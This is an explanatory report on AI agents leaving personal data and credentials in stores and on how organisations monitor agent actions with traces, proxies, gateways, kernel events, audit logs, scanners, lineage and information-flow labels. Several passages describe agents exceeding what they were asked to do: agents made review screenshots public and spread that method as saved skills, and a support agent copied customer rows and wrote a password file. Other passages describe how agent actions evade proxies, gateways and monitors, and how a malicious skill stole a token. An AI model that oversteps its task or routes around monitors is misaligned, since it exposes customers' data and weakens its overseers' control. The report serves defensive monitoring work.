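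Glow calls this reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations. One test on a game is weak evidence for that, because screenshots of Minesweeper give an agent far less reason for caution than a billing screen does. The developers' tools also contributed. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says agents at several large organisations found the program themselves, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it.

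A workaround can also spread. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some with written descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

The companies' security teams missed the images mainly because they were looking in the wrong accounts. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's own username, so an audit of the company's official GitHub account would have found nothing. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the agent ran on a developer's laptop and posted the billing screenshots to that developer's personal account, where they were still up when Glow contacted the company.

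Even a team that checked the right account could have missed the images. Developers can attach images to a release (a published version of a project) while the ordinary list of files looks empty. Many scanners also read only text, so they would miss a customer's name in a picture. Glow recommends starting with everyone who contributes to the company's private repositories, including people who have left, and checking their releases and shared snippets as well as their files.

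It is less clear how many of the images contain personal data. Glow's description for search engines mentions personal information, but the examples it details are billing records for a utility company and a withdrawal screen for an institutional client. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so these screenshots could breach a duty of confidentiality without violating the GDPR. The figure of 13,000 is a count of internal images, whether or not each one involves a privacy violation.

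If a screenshot does show a real customer, it is a violation for several reasons. The reviewers only needed to see the layout, so an invented customer would have been enough. The screenshot also violates contextual integrity, because it exposed the customer's data to everyone instead of a few colleagues. And it stayed online after the reviewers had approved the change and no longer needed it.

Mynavi News reports that on 1 September, four weeks before Glow published, GitHub added a command-line option for attaching images, although Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* says that the command line still can't attach them to private projects. The option requires write access to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. It removes the original obstacle for most users, but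 an agent that follows a saved skill may keep publishing screenshots until someone edits the skill.

### Caches, summaries, embeddings, backups and requested copies

A cache that a program deletes after ten minutes is harder to judge than a forgotten table or a public screenshot. Under the GDPR, even brief storage counts as processing, so the cache still has to serve the task. If it does, and only the agent can read it, ten minutes is easy to defend, provided the deletion removes every copy.

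Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an experiment in which HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. The requests contained fake credentials and unique web addresses, and the researchers watched for anyone who used them. Strangers opened some of the addresses days later, even though the researchers had selected a "zero retention" option meant to prevent storage. This doesn't prove that the service kept the requests, because someone could have copied an address within minutes and opened it later. Requests may also pass through resellers whose routine logging keeps the text. In either case, deleting the original cache on time would not have removed the other copy.

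A summary without names is still personal data if anyone could identify a person from it. The retailer can keep the sentence "Most complaints concerned late refunds" indefinitely, because it identifies nobody and storage limitation applies only to data in a form that permits identification. That limit does apply to "A customer in a village of 200 people returned a wheelchair on 3 March", since a neighbour could name the customer and the retailer could find the order. An agent that has removed every name may wrongly treat such text as anonymous, and a monitor that searches for names would miss the mistake.

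The same question applies to an embedding, which is a list of numbers that means nothing to a person reading it. If someone with suitable software can recover the sentence about the wheelchair, the embedding still contains information about an identifiable customer, and the retailer has to delete it when it deletes the complaint. What an attacker can recover may change as recovery methods improve, so an organisation that treats embeddings as personal data from the start avoids having to reclassify its whole index later.

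Article 5 also requires organisations to protect personal data against accidental loss, and backups are a standard way to do so. A scheduled backup with restricted access and a fixed expiry date is therefore usually defensible, provided that restoring it doesn't bring back customer records that the retailer has since deleted. An agent's improvised backup is harder to defend. Copying a customer table before a risky change is sensible, but the copy is no longer needed once someone has confirmed that the change worked. After that, it is in much the same legal position as Digi's test database.

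When a user asks an agent to copy personal data, whether the copy is a violation depends on the user's authority and the limits of the request. An instruction can't give the agent a right that the user doesn't have. A sales employee who wants the customer list for a new job isn't entitled to it, however clearly they word the instruction. A manager who may lawfully export complaints for an audit can have an agent create a file for the auditors, but that permission doesn't cover a second copy in a folder that the whole company can open. The developers in PixelLeak had asked for pictures that their reviewers could see, but the agents made them public.

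## Where a monitor can see an agent's actions

An observation point is a place in the system where a monitor can record some of what an agent does. An action passes through several of these points between the model and the disk. When the support agent copied its 4,000 customer rows, the model wrote a database statement, the software around the model sent it, and the database server carried it out. A monitor close to the model can record the manager's request but not the copied rows, while a monitor on the database can record the new table but may be unable to link it to an agent.

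*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes recording code built into the agent's software from interception at the agent's boundaries. Built-in code has direct access to details such as which tool the model chose and why. Interception requires no changes to the agent, but it captures only what crosses the boundary.

### The agent framework's own trace

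The framework is the software that runs the agent loop, so it can record each prompt, tool call and result. It usually writes this record, called a trace, as a series of spans. Each span describes one operation, with its start and end times and a reference to the operation that caused it.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each tool call and recommends recording the tool's name. The arguments and the result are "opt-in", so software that follows the conventions omits them unless a developer turns them on. With the default settings, the retailer's trace would show that the support agent called a database tool, but not that it created a table.

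This default makes sense because arguments and results often contain personal data, and storing all of them is expensive. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the trace.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A monitor that depends on particular field names may therefore stop working after an update.

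A framework records the request it passes on, but not everything that follows from it. If the agent runs a script, the trace contains the command and whatever the script printed, but not a list of the files it wrote. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent can escape this kind of monitoring with a single shell command. Recording this way mainly takes developers' time, because they have to add it to every framework the organisation uses and maintain it as the frameworks change.

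### A proxy on model traffic

A proxy sits between the agent and the model's provider and copies every request and response. Its log can record most of what the framework's trace records, because the model's responses contain the tool calls and the next request contains their results. A proxy works with any framework that lets a developer change the provider's address.

A log that saves each request in full grows quickly. Codex and similar agents resend the conversation at every step, so a proxy keeping such a log will store the same password many times. Requests are also getting longer. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the average number of tokens per request more than doubled in a year for the median customer of Datadog, which sells monitoring software.

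Datadog's article is mainly about agents the company built for its own work. The company found agents and other applications that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly, so an inventory based on the proxy's traffic would have missed them. Datadog doesn't say how many it found, and it found them with a product it sells. The problem is still plausible, since a developer needs only a key and the provider's address to bypass the proxy. If the firewall blocked direct connections to providers, such an agent would fail and its developer would have to ask for access.

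A proxy also misses anything that happens before the model receives a request. Datadog's researchers reproduced an attack in which a malicious Claude Code skill contained commands that ran while Claude Code was still preparing the skill's text. One command fetched the user's GitHub token, and the skill sent it to the attacker before the model refused to run the skill. Someone reading only the proxy's log would see the refusal and could easily conclude that the defence had worked.

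The proxy can be a security risk. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which many developers use as a proxy. A compromised proxy can read every prompt that passes through it, including any personal data.

### A gateway for tool calls

A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers, which are programs that offer tools over a protocol such as MCP. The gateway receives the tool name and arguments of each call in structured form, so it can log a complete SQL statement and block it. That makes the gateway an obvious place to enforce a rule about creating tables.

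However, a gateway covers only the tools behind it. It records the statement that made the copy if the support agent reaches the database through a tool server on the network, but not if the agent opens a shell and runs an ordinary database client. It also records nothing when the agent writes the password file with a built-in file tool, since that action never leaves the machine.

The organisation has to route every tool through the gateway, including any that developers add later. It also has to block other connections, or actions that bypass the gateway won't appear in its log. The gateway makes each call slightly slower, and if it fails, the agents that rely on it lose access to their tools.

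### Operating-system events

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator run small, verified programs inside the kernel to record these requests. Tetragon and Falco, mentioned in the first section, both use it. An agent can't avoid this recording by switching from its file tool to a Python script, because both open files through the kernel.

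The records show little about what an action meant, though. For the password file, they would include the path and the process that wrote it, but not the text or why it was written. They also include events from every other program on the machine.

AgentSight records an agent's model traffic as well as its system events, to try to recover the meaning that the events alone lack. One eBPF program attaches to an encryption library's functions, where it can read messages to and from the model unencrypted. Another records when programs start, open files and make connections. AgentSight follows the processes that the agent starts, along with their child processes, and discards events from the rest of the machine.

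The monitor then links the model's responses to the events that followed. It looks for an event in the agent's family of processes within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and for text that appears in both, such as a file name. A second language model then reads the linked record and assesses whether the behaviour is suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Claude Code on three programming tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9% longer, or 2.9% on average. This slowdown is small, but the figures leave out the cost of running the second model. There is much less evidence on how well AgentSight detects attacks. In one staged attack, hidden text on a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model correctly identified an attack.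 A single success can't show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

An administrator has to install kernel monitoring on every machine where agents run, which isn't possible if another company operates the machine. A monitoring tool may also be incompatible with some kernel versions. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a tool that uses eBPF to block actions as well as record them. In *guardscope*'s tests, that tool failed to load on two of three kernel versions.

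### Database audit logs

A database audit log records statements as the server receives them, whether they come from a tool server, a shell command or a script. pgAudit, a widely used audit extension for PostgreSQL, sorts statements into classes that an administrator can turn on separately, including READ for queries and DDL for statements that create or change tables. The support agent's statement read one table and created another, so a log with both classes would show which table the rows came from and which table they went to.

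According to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*, the default setting is "none", so pgAudit records nothing until someone chooses which classes of statement to log. Each entry includes the command, the table's name and the full statement, according to documentation from pgEdge, a database company. Administrators must use a separate PostgreSQL setting to add other details, such as the account and the time.

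Programs often send values separately from the SQL statement, and pgAudit logs those values only if an administrator turns that setting on. This keeps customers' details out of the log, but it can hide which customer an agent looked up.

The audit log contains nothing about the password file, because the agent wrote that file outside the database. The log also doesn't show what the agent did with the rows it read. Recording all reads on a busy database produces a very large log, and most of it has nothing to do with agents.

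### Periodic scans of stores

A periodic scan searches the organisation's tables, files and repositories for personal data and credentials instead of recording actions. It can find the support agent's table and password file however the agent made them, as well as copies made before monitoring began. It is also well suited to violations like Digi's forgotten test database. The next section explains how software recognises personal data and credentials.

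But a scan can't find data that is created and deleted between runs, such as the signing key that one skill wrote to a shared folder. Even if the data stays, a weekly scan will miss a password file created at a random time for three and a half days on average.

A scan also covers only the stores on its list. For the companies in PixelLeak, that list would have had to include employees' personal accounts. Scanning large stores is expensive, and the scanner needs an account that can read every store it scans, which makes that account a valuable target. A file's owner and creation date may help an investigator, but they rarely identify the session that wrote the file.

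### The support agent at all six points

The table below assumes that the retailer's database runs on its own server, that the agent wrote the password with a built-in file tool, and that the retailer has turned on argument and result recording.

| Observation point | Copy of 4,000 rows | Password file | Link to the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework trace | The statement and the row count | The request to write the file, with the password if the model included it | Direct |
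| Proxy on model traffic | The statement and the row count | The same as the framework trace | Only if requests carry a session identifier |
| Tool gateway | The statement, if the database tool is behind the gateway | Nothing | Only if calls carry a session identifier |
| Operating-system events on the agent's machine | A connection to the database server | The file's path and the process that wrote it | Through the process, if a record links it to the session |
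| Database audit log | The statement and the name of the new table | Nothing | The database account, but perhaps not the session |
| Periodic scan | The table and the names in it, if it still exists | The file and the password, if the folder is on the list | Usually none |

Only the scan examines the copied names, which never entered the context window. A monitor could detect the copy much sooner from the statement, which four of the other points could record.

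No single source in the table is enough to investigate both violations quickly. The framework trace comes closest, but only if the retailer changes the default settings and the agent doesn't hide the work inside a script. If the agent does hide it there, adding the database log would cover the database table, and adding kernel events would cover the file.

### Measuring what controls miss

The November 2026 paper *guardscope* measures how much a control's position affects its coverage. It lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool server over the network, starting a background process that outlives the call, or handing a job to a scheduler. It also defines eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls, and works out which paths each arrangement would check.

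A gateway for network tool servers checks one of the 15 paths, a gateway that also covers local tool servers checks three, and the agent's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel could check 13. Five paths, including background processes and scheduled jobs, bypass every control outside the kernel, so an organisation can't cover them by adding another gateway. These figures leave out paths whose coverage depends on how an organisation sets up its software.

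The researchers then tested the analysis by replaying a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software, without a live model, so that every run was the same. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the control's log. Before each run, they required the control to refuse a test action, because a control that was still starting up would otherwise have looked like one that missed everything.

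A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which were direct network connections, program launches, file writes and attempts to read credentials. ActPlane, the kernel control, checked seven of those eight but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. Going by these results, using all three controls would cover 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers didn't test that combination.

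ActPlane's result is also a reason for caution about the figure of 13 paths, which describes what a control in the kernel could check if it had all the necessary hooks (the points where it attaches to the system). A real product has only some of these hooks, and the label "kernel-level" doesn't specify which kinds of event it records, so a buyer should ask.

The study's 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The study also counts an action as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

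The study's classification of Claude Code's file tools looks doubtful. It lists the tools for reading and writing files under a path that permission systems do not check, yet Claude Code has permission rules that can deny access to particular files. The researchers classified Claude Code from its documentation and ran their tests on another agent program, Pi. An organisation that uses Claude Code should test for itself whether the permission rules apply to these tools.

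### Joining the records

To investigate the new table, the retailer has to match an entry in the database log to a session in the framework's trace. The most reliable way is to put the same session identifier in both. In *guardscope*'s tests, each tool call includes the identifier, and the control copies it into its own record.

A database connection can carry an identifier too. PostgreSQL lets a program name its connection, and an administrator can include that name in every log entry. If the framework uses the session identifier as the name, the log will show which session created the table. The agent could change the name with a SQL command, so the identifier is useful evidence but not proof.

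Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to rely on timestamps. Suppose the database log shows that someone created the table at 14:02:07, and two sessions of the support agent were waiting for the database then. The times alone can't show which session was responsible. The text of the statement could, but only if the framework recorded the tool's arguments. Clocks on different machines may also disagree. AgentSight can match model traffic to system events within a half-second window because it records both on one machine.

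Giving each agent its own database account makes the search much easier. Many organisations instead use a shared service account, a login that several programs use. If the support agent, the retailer's website and two analysts all log in as `crm_app`, the database log will show only that `crm_app` created the table. The retailer can't tell from that entry whether an agent was involved. It also can't work out what is normal for the agent, because the account's history mixes the work of people and programs. Suspending the account to stop the agent would also take down the website.

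Borrowing a person's login causes similar confusion. Levine and colleagues point out that when an agent uses an engineer's token, the service it contacts may record that the engineer read the customer data. They recommend keeping three identities in the trace: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving system accepted. For the support agent's table, these would be the manager, the agent and its database account.

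According to TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, OpenTelemetry's standard fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show which software ran but not who authorised it. For now, an organisation has to add that information itself.

A survey by 1Password, which sells password management software, suggests that many organisations have trouble identifying which agent did what. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) describes the responses of 1,000 employees at US companies with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security and half in software development. Of all respondents, 71% reported gaps in their company's view of which agents were using credentials, as did half of those who called their company's approach "highly secure".

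The survey's claim that agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations is weaker. 1Password surveyed employees, not organisations, and people who can't tell what agents access can't reliably say how much of it is unapproved. Atwell acknowledges that nobody can offer more than a best guess. 1Password also has an interest in the result because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, it is building a product that links each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it.

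### What a log entry needs

Just over half of 1Password's respondents wanted a complete audit trail. Whether a trail is complete depends on the questions an investigator will ask. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a log format that requires identifiers for the session and each event, but makes the agent's identifier and the affected items optional. For monitoring stored data, both should be required, because if an agent creates a new table, a log entry that doesn't name the table is of little use to someone who has to delete it.

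*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds the purpose of the action, the permissions in force and the decision of any control that checked it. If one agent delegates work to another, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording both agents and a reference to the task that started the work. Together, these suggestions would produce an entry like this for the support agent's copy:

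| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event identifier and time | Event 31, 14:02:07 UTC |
| Session and parent session | Session 8842, no parent |
| Agent, software version and model | Support agent, version 3.2, exact model name |
| Person who started the work | The manager's user identifier |
| Account that the database accepted | `support_agent` |
| Purpose | Summarise recent refund complaints |
| Tool and action | Database tool, create table from query |
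| Source and destination | `customers`, `refund_work` |
| Result | Success, 4,000 rows |
| Permission and decision | Table creation allowed, with the rule that allowed it |
| Reference to the full content | Location and hash of the statement |

The last field lets the organisation keep sensitive content out of the main log. A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of text. An investigator can use it to check that the stored statement hasn't changed, but can't normally reconstruct the statement from it. Short passwords are an exception, because someone could hash likely passwords and look for a match. A later section covers how long the organisation should keep the content itself.

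Entries of this kind take up little space. In an example from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), each entry takes 512 bytes, so a session with 1,000 recorded events produces about half a megabyte. A million such sessions a day would produce about half a terabyte, plus whatever content the organisation keeps. According to the same paper, writing the entries adds little delay, while scanning the content takes far longer. An organisation could therefore record every action as it happens and scan the content afterwards, but it would then take longer to discover an exposed password.

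## Recognising sensitive data and tracing its copies

To scan content, an organisation needs a recogniser, which is software that detects personal data and credentials in text. A recogniser could flag the password in the support agent's configuration file and the email addresses in its new table, but it couldn't show where the addresses came from or which other files contain them. To find that out, the retailer has to trace copies, either by comparing the data it finds with records it already holds or by recording each copy as the agent makes it.

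### Recognising credentials

Some credentials are easy to recognise because the issuing service gives them a fixed prefix. GitHub's classic personal access tokens start with `ghp_`, and the identifiers of long-lived keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, start with `AKIA`. A program can search for the prefix followed by the right number of characters, and ordinary text rarely matches.

A password that a person made up has no prefix, which is largely why the two scanners in Apiiro's test missed so many secrets. Some scanners therefore also look for text that seems random. They use a measure called entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. If a string has k different characters, and these make up fractions p₁ to pₖ of its length, its entropy in bits per character is:

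H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Suppose the retailer's database password is "Summer2026!", which has 11 characters. The letter m and the digit 2 appear twice, so each makes up 2/11 of the string, and each of the other seven characters makes up 1/11:

H = 7 × (1/11) × log₂ 11 + 2 × (2/11) × log₂ (11/2) ≈ 2.2 + 0.9 = 3.1

In a 20-character key with no repeats, each character makes up 1/20 of the string, so the entropy is H = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per character. A scanner with a threshold of 4 would flag the key but miss the password.

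No password of that length could reach the threshold. A string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, so anything shorter than 16 characters scores below 4, even if a computer generated it at random. Repeated characters lower the score. If four characters in a 20-character key each appear twice and the rest appear once, the key scores 3.9. About a third of random 20-character keys made of letters and digits have enough repeats to fall below 4. A key in hexadecimal notation cannot score above 4 at any length, because the notation has only 16 different characters.

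Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch "Summer2026!", but it would also flag `refund_work`, the name of the agent's new table, which scores 3.3. The formula measures only how evenly a string uses its characters, not their order, so the first twenty letters of the alphabet score the same as the 20-character key.

The surrounding text is often a better clue, since people tend to write a password after a word like "password". But the clue can take unexpected forms. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a key for Microsoft's Azure service that appeared in an agent's log when a debugging command listed the programs running on the machine. The key was inside an expression that supplied a default value for an environment variable, so a scanner that looked only for known prefixes or simple assignments could easily have missed it.

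A scanner can also test whether a suspected credential works. With an AWS key, it can look up which account the key belongs to, which changes nothing in the account. If AWS returns the account, the key is live. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the scanner may be unable to reach the service. For example, the retailer's database might accept connections only from the retailer's own servers, so a scanner elsewhere would wrongly report the password as dead. Testing a credential means using it, so an organisation should test only credentials for its own accounts and expect the attempts to look like a thief's in the logs.

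### Recognising personal data

Some kinds of personal data have a built-in check. To test a payment card number, software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the remaining digits to 8, which makes 30, so the number passes. However, developers use this number for testing, and it belongs to no customer.

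About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the same test. If the retailer's order numbers had 16 digits, a table of 4,000 orders would produce about 400 false matches, unless the recogniser also checked the opening digits that identify the card network. US social security numbers have no check digit. Xia and Park criticise a redaction tool that treats any groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens as a social security number, because harmless numbers can have the same format.

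Names have no fixed format, so recognisers usually find them with a named-entity model. Developers train the model on text in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations, and it then predicts which words in new text belong to each category. It relies heavily on the surrounding words. In "Rose called about her refund", Rose is clearly a person, but a database column containing only the word "Rose" gives the model little context.

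Some sensitive text, such as a note about a customer's hospital appointments, contains no names or numbers. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, from the SANS Technology Institute, argues that most commercial detection still relies on patterns and keywords, even though whether data is sensitive depends on context. It asks whether language models could do better.

Xia and Park provide some evidence, from a test on 30 filenames, that a small language model can find sensitive filenames that rules miss. Rules alone flagged only sensitive filenames (a precision of 1) but found 40% of them (a recall of 0.4). Adding the model raised recall to 1, but about one flag in six was then false (a precision of about 0.83, judging by the paper's combined score). Because the test was so small, these rates could be quite different on an organisation's own files.

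The language model was also far slower, typically taking 742 milliseconds, whereas the rules processed a whole agent turn in 14 microseconds. A monitor could therefore apply rules to everything and use a language model only where context matters, such as in free-text notes. SlotGuard accepts the model's suggestion only if the exact words appear in the original text. This filters out made-up findings but doesn't recover the ones the model misses. An organisation should also run the model on its own machines, as SlotGuard does, so that scans don't send customers' details to another company.

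### A credential in two pieces

SlotGuard is a program that sits between an agent and the model's provider. Before any text leaves the machine, it replaces each secret it recognises with a fake value in the same format. It puts the real value back only when a tool on the machine needs it.

To test it, Xia and Park generated 200 artificial sessions containing 852 planted credentials. Some appeared whole, some were inside longer text or in an altered form, and 200 were split into pieces. For example, one command might print the first half of an access token and a later command the second half. Neither half matches the pattern for a token, but the provider receives the whole conversation and can put them together.

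Two simpler methods failed to protect credentials that were split into pieces. One replaced secrets with labels such as "API_KEY", and the other used SlotGuard's fake values but kept no record of related text. Each leaked all 200 split credentials, or 23.5% of all credentials, and none of the others. Each also leaked something in every session, but apparently only because every session contained exactly one split credential.

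The full version of SlotGuard keeps a graph for each session that links a protected value to its fragments, altered forms and later mentions. With the graph, none of the 852 credentials leaked in a test that Xia and Park designed themselves. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how often credentials are split into fragments in real sessions. The graph relies on patterns and keywords, so it doesn't handle paraphrases. Xia and Park also did not test whether a determined attacker could reconstruct a hidden value from the remaining text.

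How a tool hides sensitive values also affects whether the agent can still complete its tasks. On 200 test tasks, replacing the values with generic labels cut the success rate to 2.5% for all four models tested, because the agents needed usable file paths and commands. With SlotGuard, the success rate was 89.5% to 100%, compared with 93.5% to 100% on the original text.

SlotGuard protects only the text that goes to the provider. If the support agent ran a command that copied the database password into its configuration file without printing it, SlotGuard would have nothing to replace, and the file would contain the real password.

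### Matching known records

An organisation already has many of the values it wants to find. The retailer's customer details are in a table, and its database password should be in a secrets manager. The retailer can search its other data stores for those exact values instead of judging text by its appearance, so it can find a password like "Summer2026!" regardless of its entropy.

Giving the scanner a plain list of customers and passwords would create another copy to protect. The scanner can instead store a fingerprint of each value, which is a hash of the value in a standard form, for example without spaces or capital letters. It then computes fingerprints for the words and short phrases in a file and checks them against the stored ones. An ordinary hash protects phone numbers and short passwords poorly, so the scanner should use a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key.

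SlotGuard uses a keyed hash to identify the names and file paths it hides. For a value v of type τ(v), the identifier is

u(v) = HMACₖ(τ(v) ∥ v)

where HMAC is a standard keyed hash, k is the session's key and ∥ joins two pieces of text. A file path gets the same identifier throughout a session and a different one in the next session, so nobody can use the identifiers to link sessions. The retailer would have to keep one key for much longer, because a fingerprint it computes today must match a copy it finds next month.

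Common values cause false matches. The surname Rose, for example, appears in many files unrelated to customers. The scanner can reduce false matches by requiring several values from the same customer, since one person's surname, postcode and order number rarely appear together by chance.

Exact matching fails when the copy still differs from the original after both are converted to the standard form. A date of birth written in words won't match one in digits unless the scanner converts both to the same format. A sentence like the earlier one about the returned wheelchair may contain no matching value. The retailer also has to update its fingerprints regularly, or the scanner will miss customers who registered since the last update.

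### The lineage of the support agent's table

A match shows that a file contains the retailer's data but not how the data got there. Data lineage is a record of which data came from which. At column level, it lists the source columns for each column in a table. Software can often work this out from the SQL statement, which the database's audit log can supply. Suppose the support agent ran this one:

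```sql
CREATE TABLE refund_work AS
SELECT customer_id,
       email AS contact,
       LEFT(postcode, 2) AS area,
       complaint AS note
FROM customers
WHERE refund_requested;
```

The lineage would be:

| Column in `refund_work` | Source in `customers` | Change |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_id` | `customer_id` | None |
| `contact` | `email` | New name |
| `area` | `postcode` | First two characters only |
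| `note` | `complaint` | New name |

A scanner that classifies columns by name might miss `note`, but the lineage shows that this column contains the customers' complaints, some of which mention health. If the retailer has already marked `complaint` as sensitive, software can mark `note` as soon as the statement appears in the log, without reading any rows.

The last line of the statement uses the column `refund_requested` to select customers for the new table. The column itself isn't copied, but anyone who finds a customer in the table learns that she asked for a refund. A lineage tool that tracks only copied columns would miss this.

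Lineage is especially useful for deletion. When a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, the lineage record shows that the agent copied data from `customers` to `refund_work`, and her customer number identifies the row. If the agent had copied only the area and the note, the retailer would know which table to search but might struggle to find her row.

Lineage loses track of data that leaves the database and returns. It can trace the support agent's copy because the database made it in a single step. But if the agent reads the rows into its context window and then writes them to a new table with a second statement, that statement contains the customers' details as plain text and doesn't name the table they came from. A search of the context window can find the details in this second case but not in the first, where they never leave the database, so the two methods complement each other.

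### Provenance labels

A provenance label is a tag that records where data came from and travels with its copies. Unlike column-level lineage, labels can follow a single value from one tool to another. They come from information-flow control, a field of computer security, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on them from as early as 1976.

The basic rule is that an output takes the union of its inputs' labels. If L(x) is the set of labels on x, and a function f combines several inputs, then:

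L(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

For example, if an agent combines a complaint labelled {customers} with a supplier's price list labelled {suppliers}, the result has the label {customers, suppliers}. A person may read the result only if they may read every input. If Ana and Ben may read the complaint, and Ben and Carla may read the price list, only Ben may read the result.

Many systems use simpler labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a common scheme with one label for confidentiality (public or secret) and another for integrity (trusted or untrusted). An output is secret if any of its inputs is secret, and untrusted if any is untrusted. The integrity label helps against hostile text because anything derived from an untrusted source, such as a stranger's complaint, stays untrusted.

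In an ordinary program, the code specifies which values go into each calculation, so the labels stay fairly precise. With a language model, any word of the output could depend on any part of the context window. There is no reliable way to check which parts the model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Once the support agent has read a few customer rows, everything it writes gets the label {customers}, even the note "Task finished". If the retailer prohibits customer data in a shared folder, a monitor would raise an alert when the agent saved that note there.

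*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) identifies a fundamental limitation of basic label tracking. When a tool returns confidential or untrusted data, the whole conversation takes on that data's label, and the policy then restricts which tools the agent can call.

An organisation can allow a trusted program or a person to remove a label. For example, last year's total number of complaints comes entirely from customer data but identifies nobody, so the retailer could safely remove its label. The retailer should not let the model that read the complaints decide this, because a hostile complaint might cause the model to remove the label from other data.

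### Keeping data outside the model

Labels spread much less if the model never reads the labelled data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft that can store a tool's result in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to send the contents to the complaints team without having read them itself. FIDES hides a result only if adding it to the conversation would raise the conversation's label. The support agent would still get the list of tables directly, but the customer rows would go into a variable.

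Sometimes the model needs information about the hidden data to choose the next step. FIDES lets it inspect a variable through constrained decoding, which restricts the answer to a fixed format. If the only possible answers are yes and no, a hostile complaint can influence the answer but can't pass an instruction through it. Each answer still reveals a little about the data, so the system has to track the labels on the answers as well.

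CaMeL, which Google DeepMind also published in 2025, divides the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains the original design. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. A separate software interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

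For the refund summary, the plan might fetch the complaints, have the quarantined model extract the reason for each, and count the reasons. The privileged model writes this plan without reading any complaints, so an instruction hidden in one can't add a step that saves the password. The instruction could still make the quarantined model report a false reason. The labels help if the plan itself mishandles data, since a policy based on them could block writing customer data to a folder that the whole company can read.

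*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to prompt injection, while completing a comparable share of tasks. This is strong evidence that CaMeL protects against manipulation by hostile text, but much weaker evidence that it stops agents from copying too much data as a shortcut or because of a careless request, which AgentDojo doesn't test.

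CaMeL uses Python, and according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), features such as error handling make it hard to establish in advance where data will flow. For example, if a plan stops with an error whenever a customer is under 18, anyone who notices the error learns something about the customer's age, even though no labelled value has moved. The paper recommends using a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead.

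*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a way of writing rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run. It also covers liveness, the requirement that something must eventually happen, such as the deletion of a working table after a task. A check on individual tool calls can't express this kind of requirement.

Neither FIDES nor CaMeL automatically labels the support agent's table. The software around the model can label the status line that the database returns, but the 4,000 copied rows are now in an unlabelled table. If another session reads `refund_work` the next day, the agent will treat the data as unlabelled unless the database tool reports that the rows came from `customers`. The retailer could use column-level lineage to supply the missing label.

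### The Dragos experiment

Recognisers, lineage and labels work only where an organisation can inspect data or record its movement. A canary is a fake credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any use of it shows that someone has obtained it, so it can reveal a leak even where the organisation can't inspect or track data.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos's 2026 experiment with canaries revealed breaches at three AI providers. The bait in its nearly two million prompts included AWS keys, passwords, private web addresses and the names of code repositories. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Dragos sent each secret only once, to a single provider. The AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that Dragos logged all activity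 in these accounts and could match each attempt to the original prompt, model and privacy setting.

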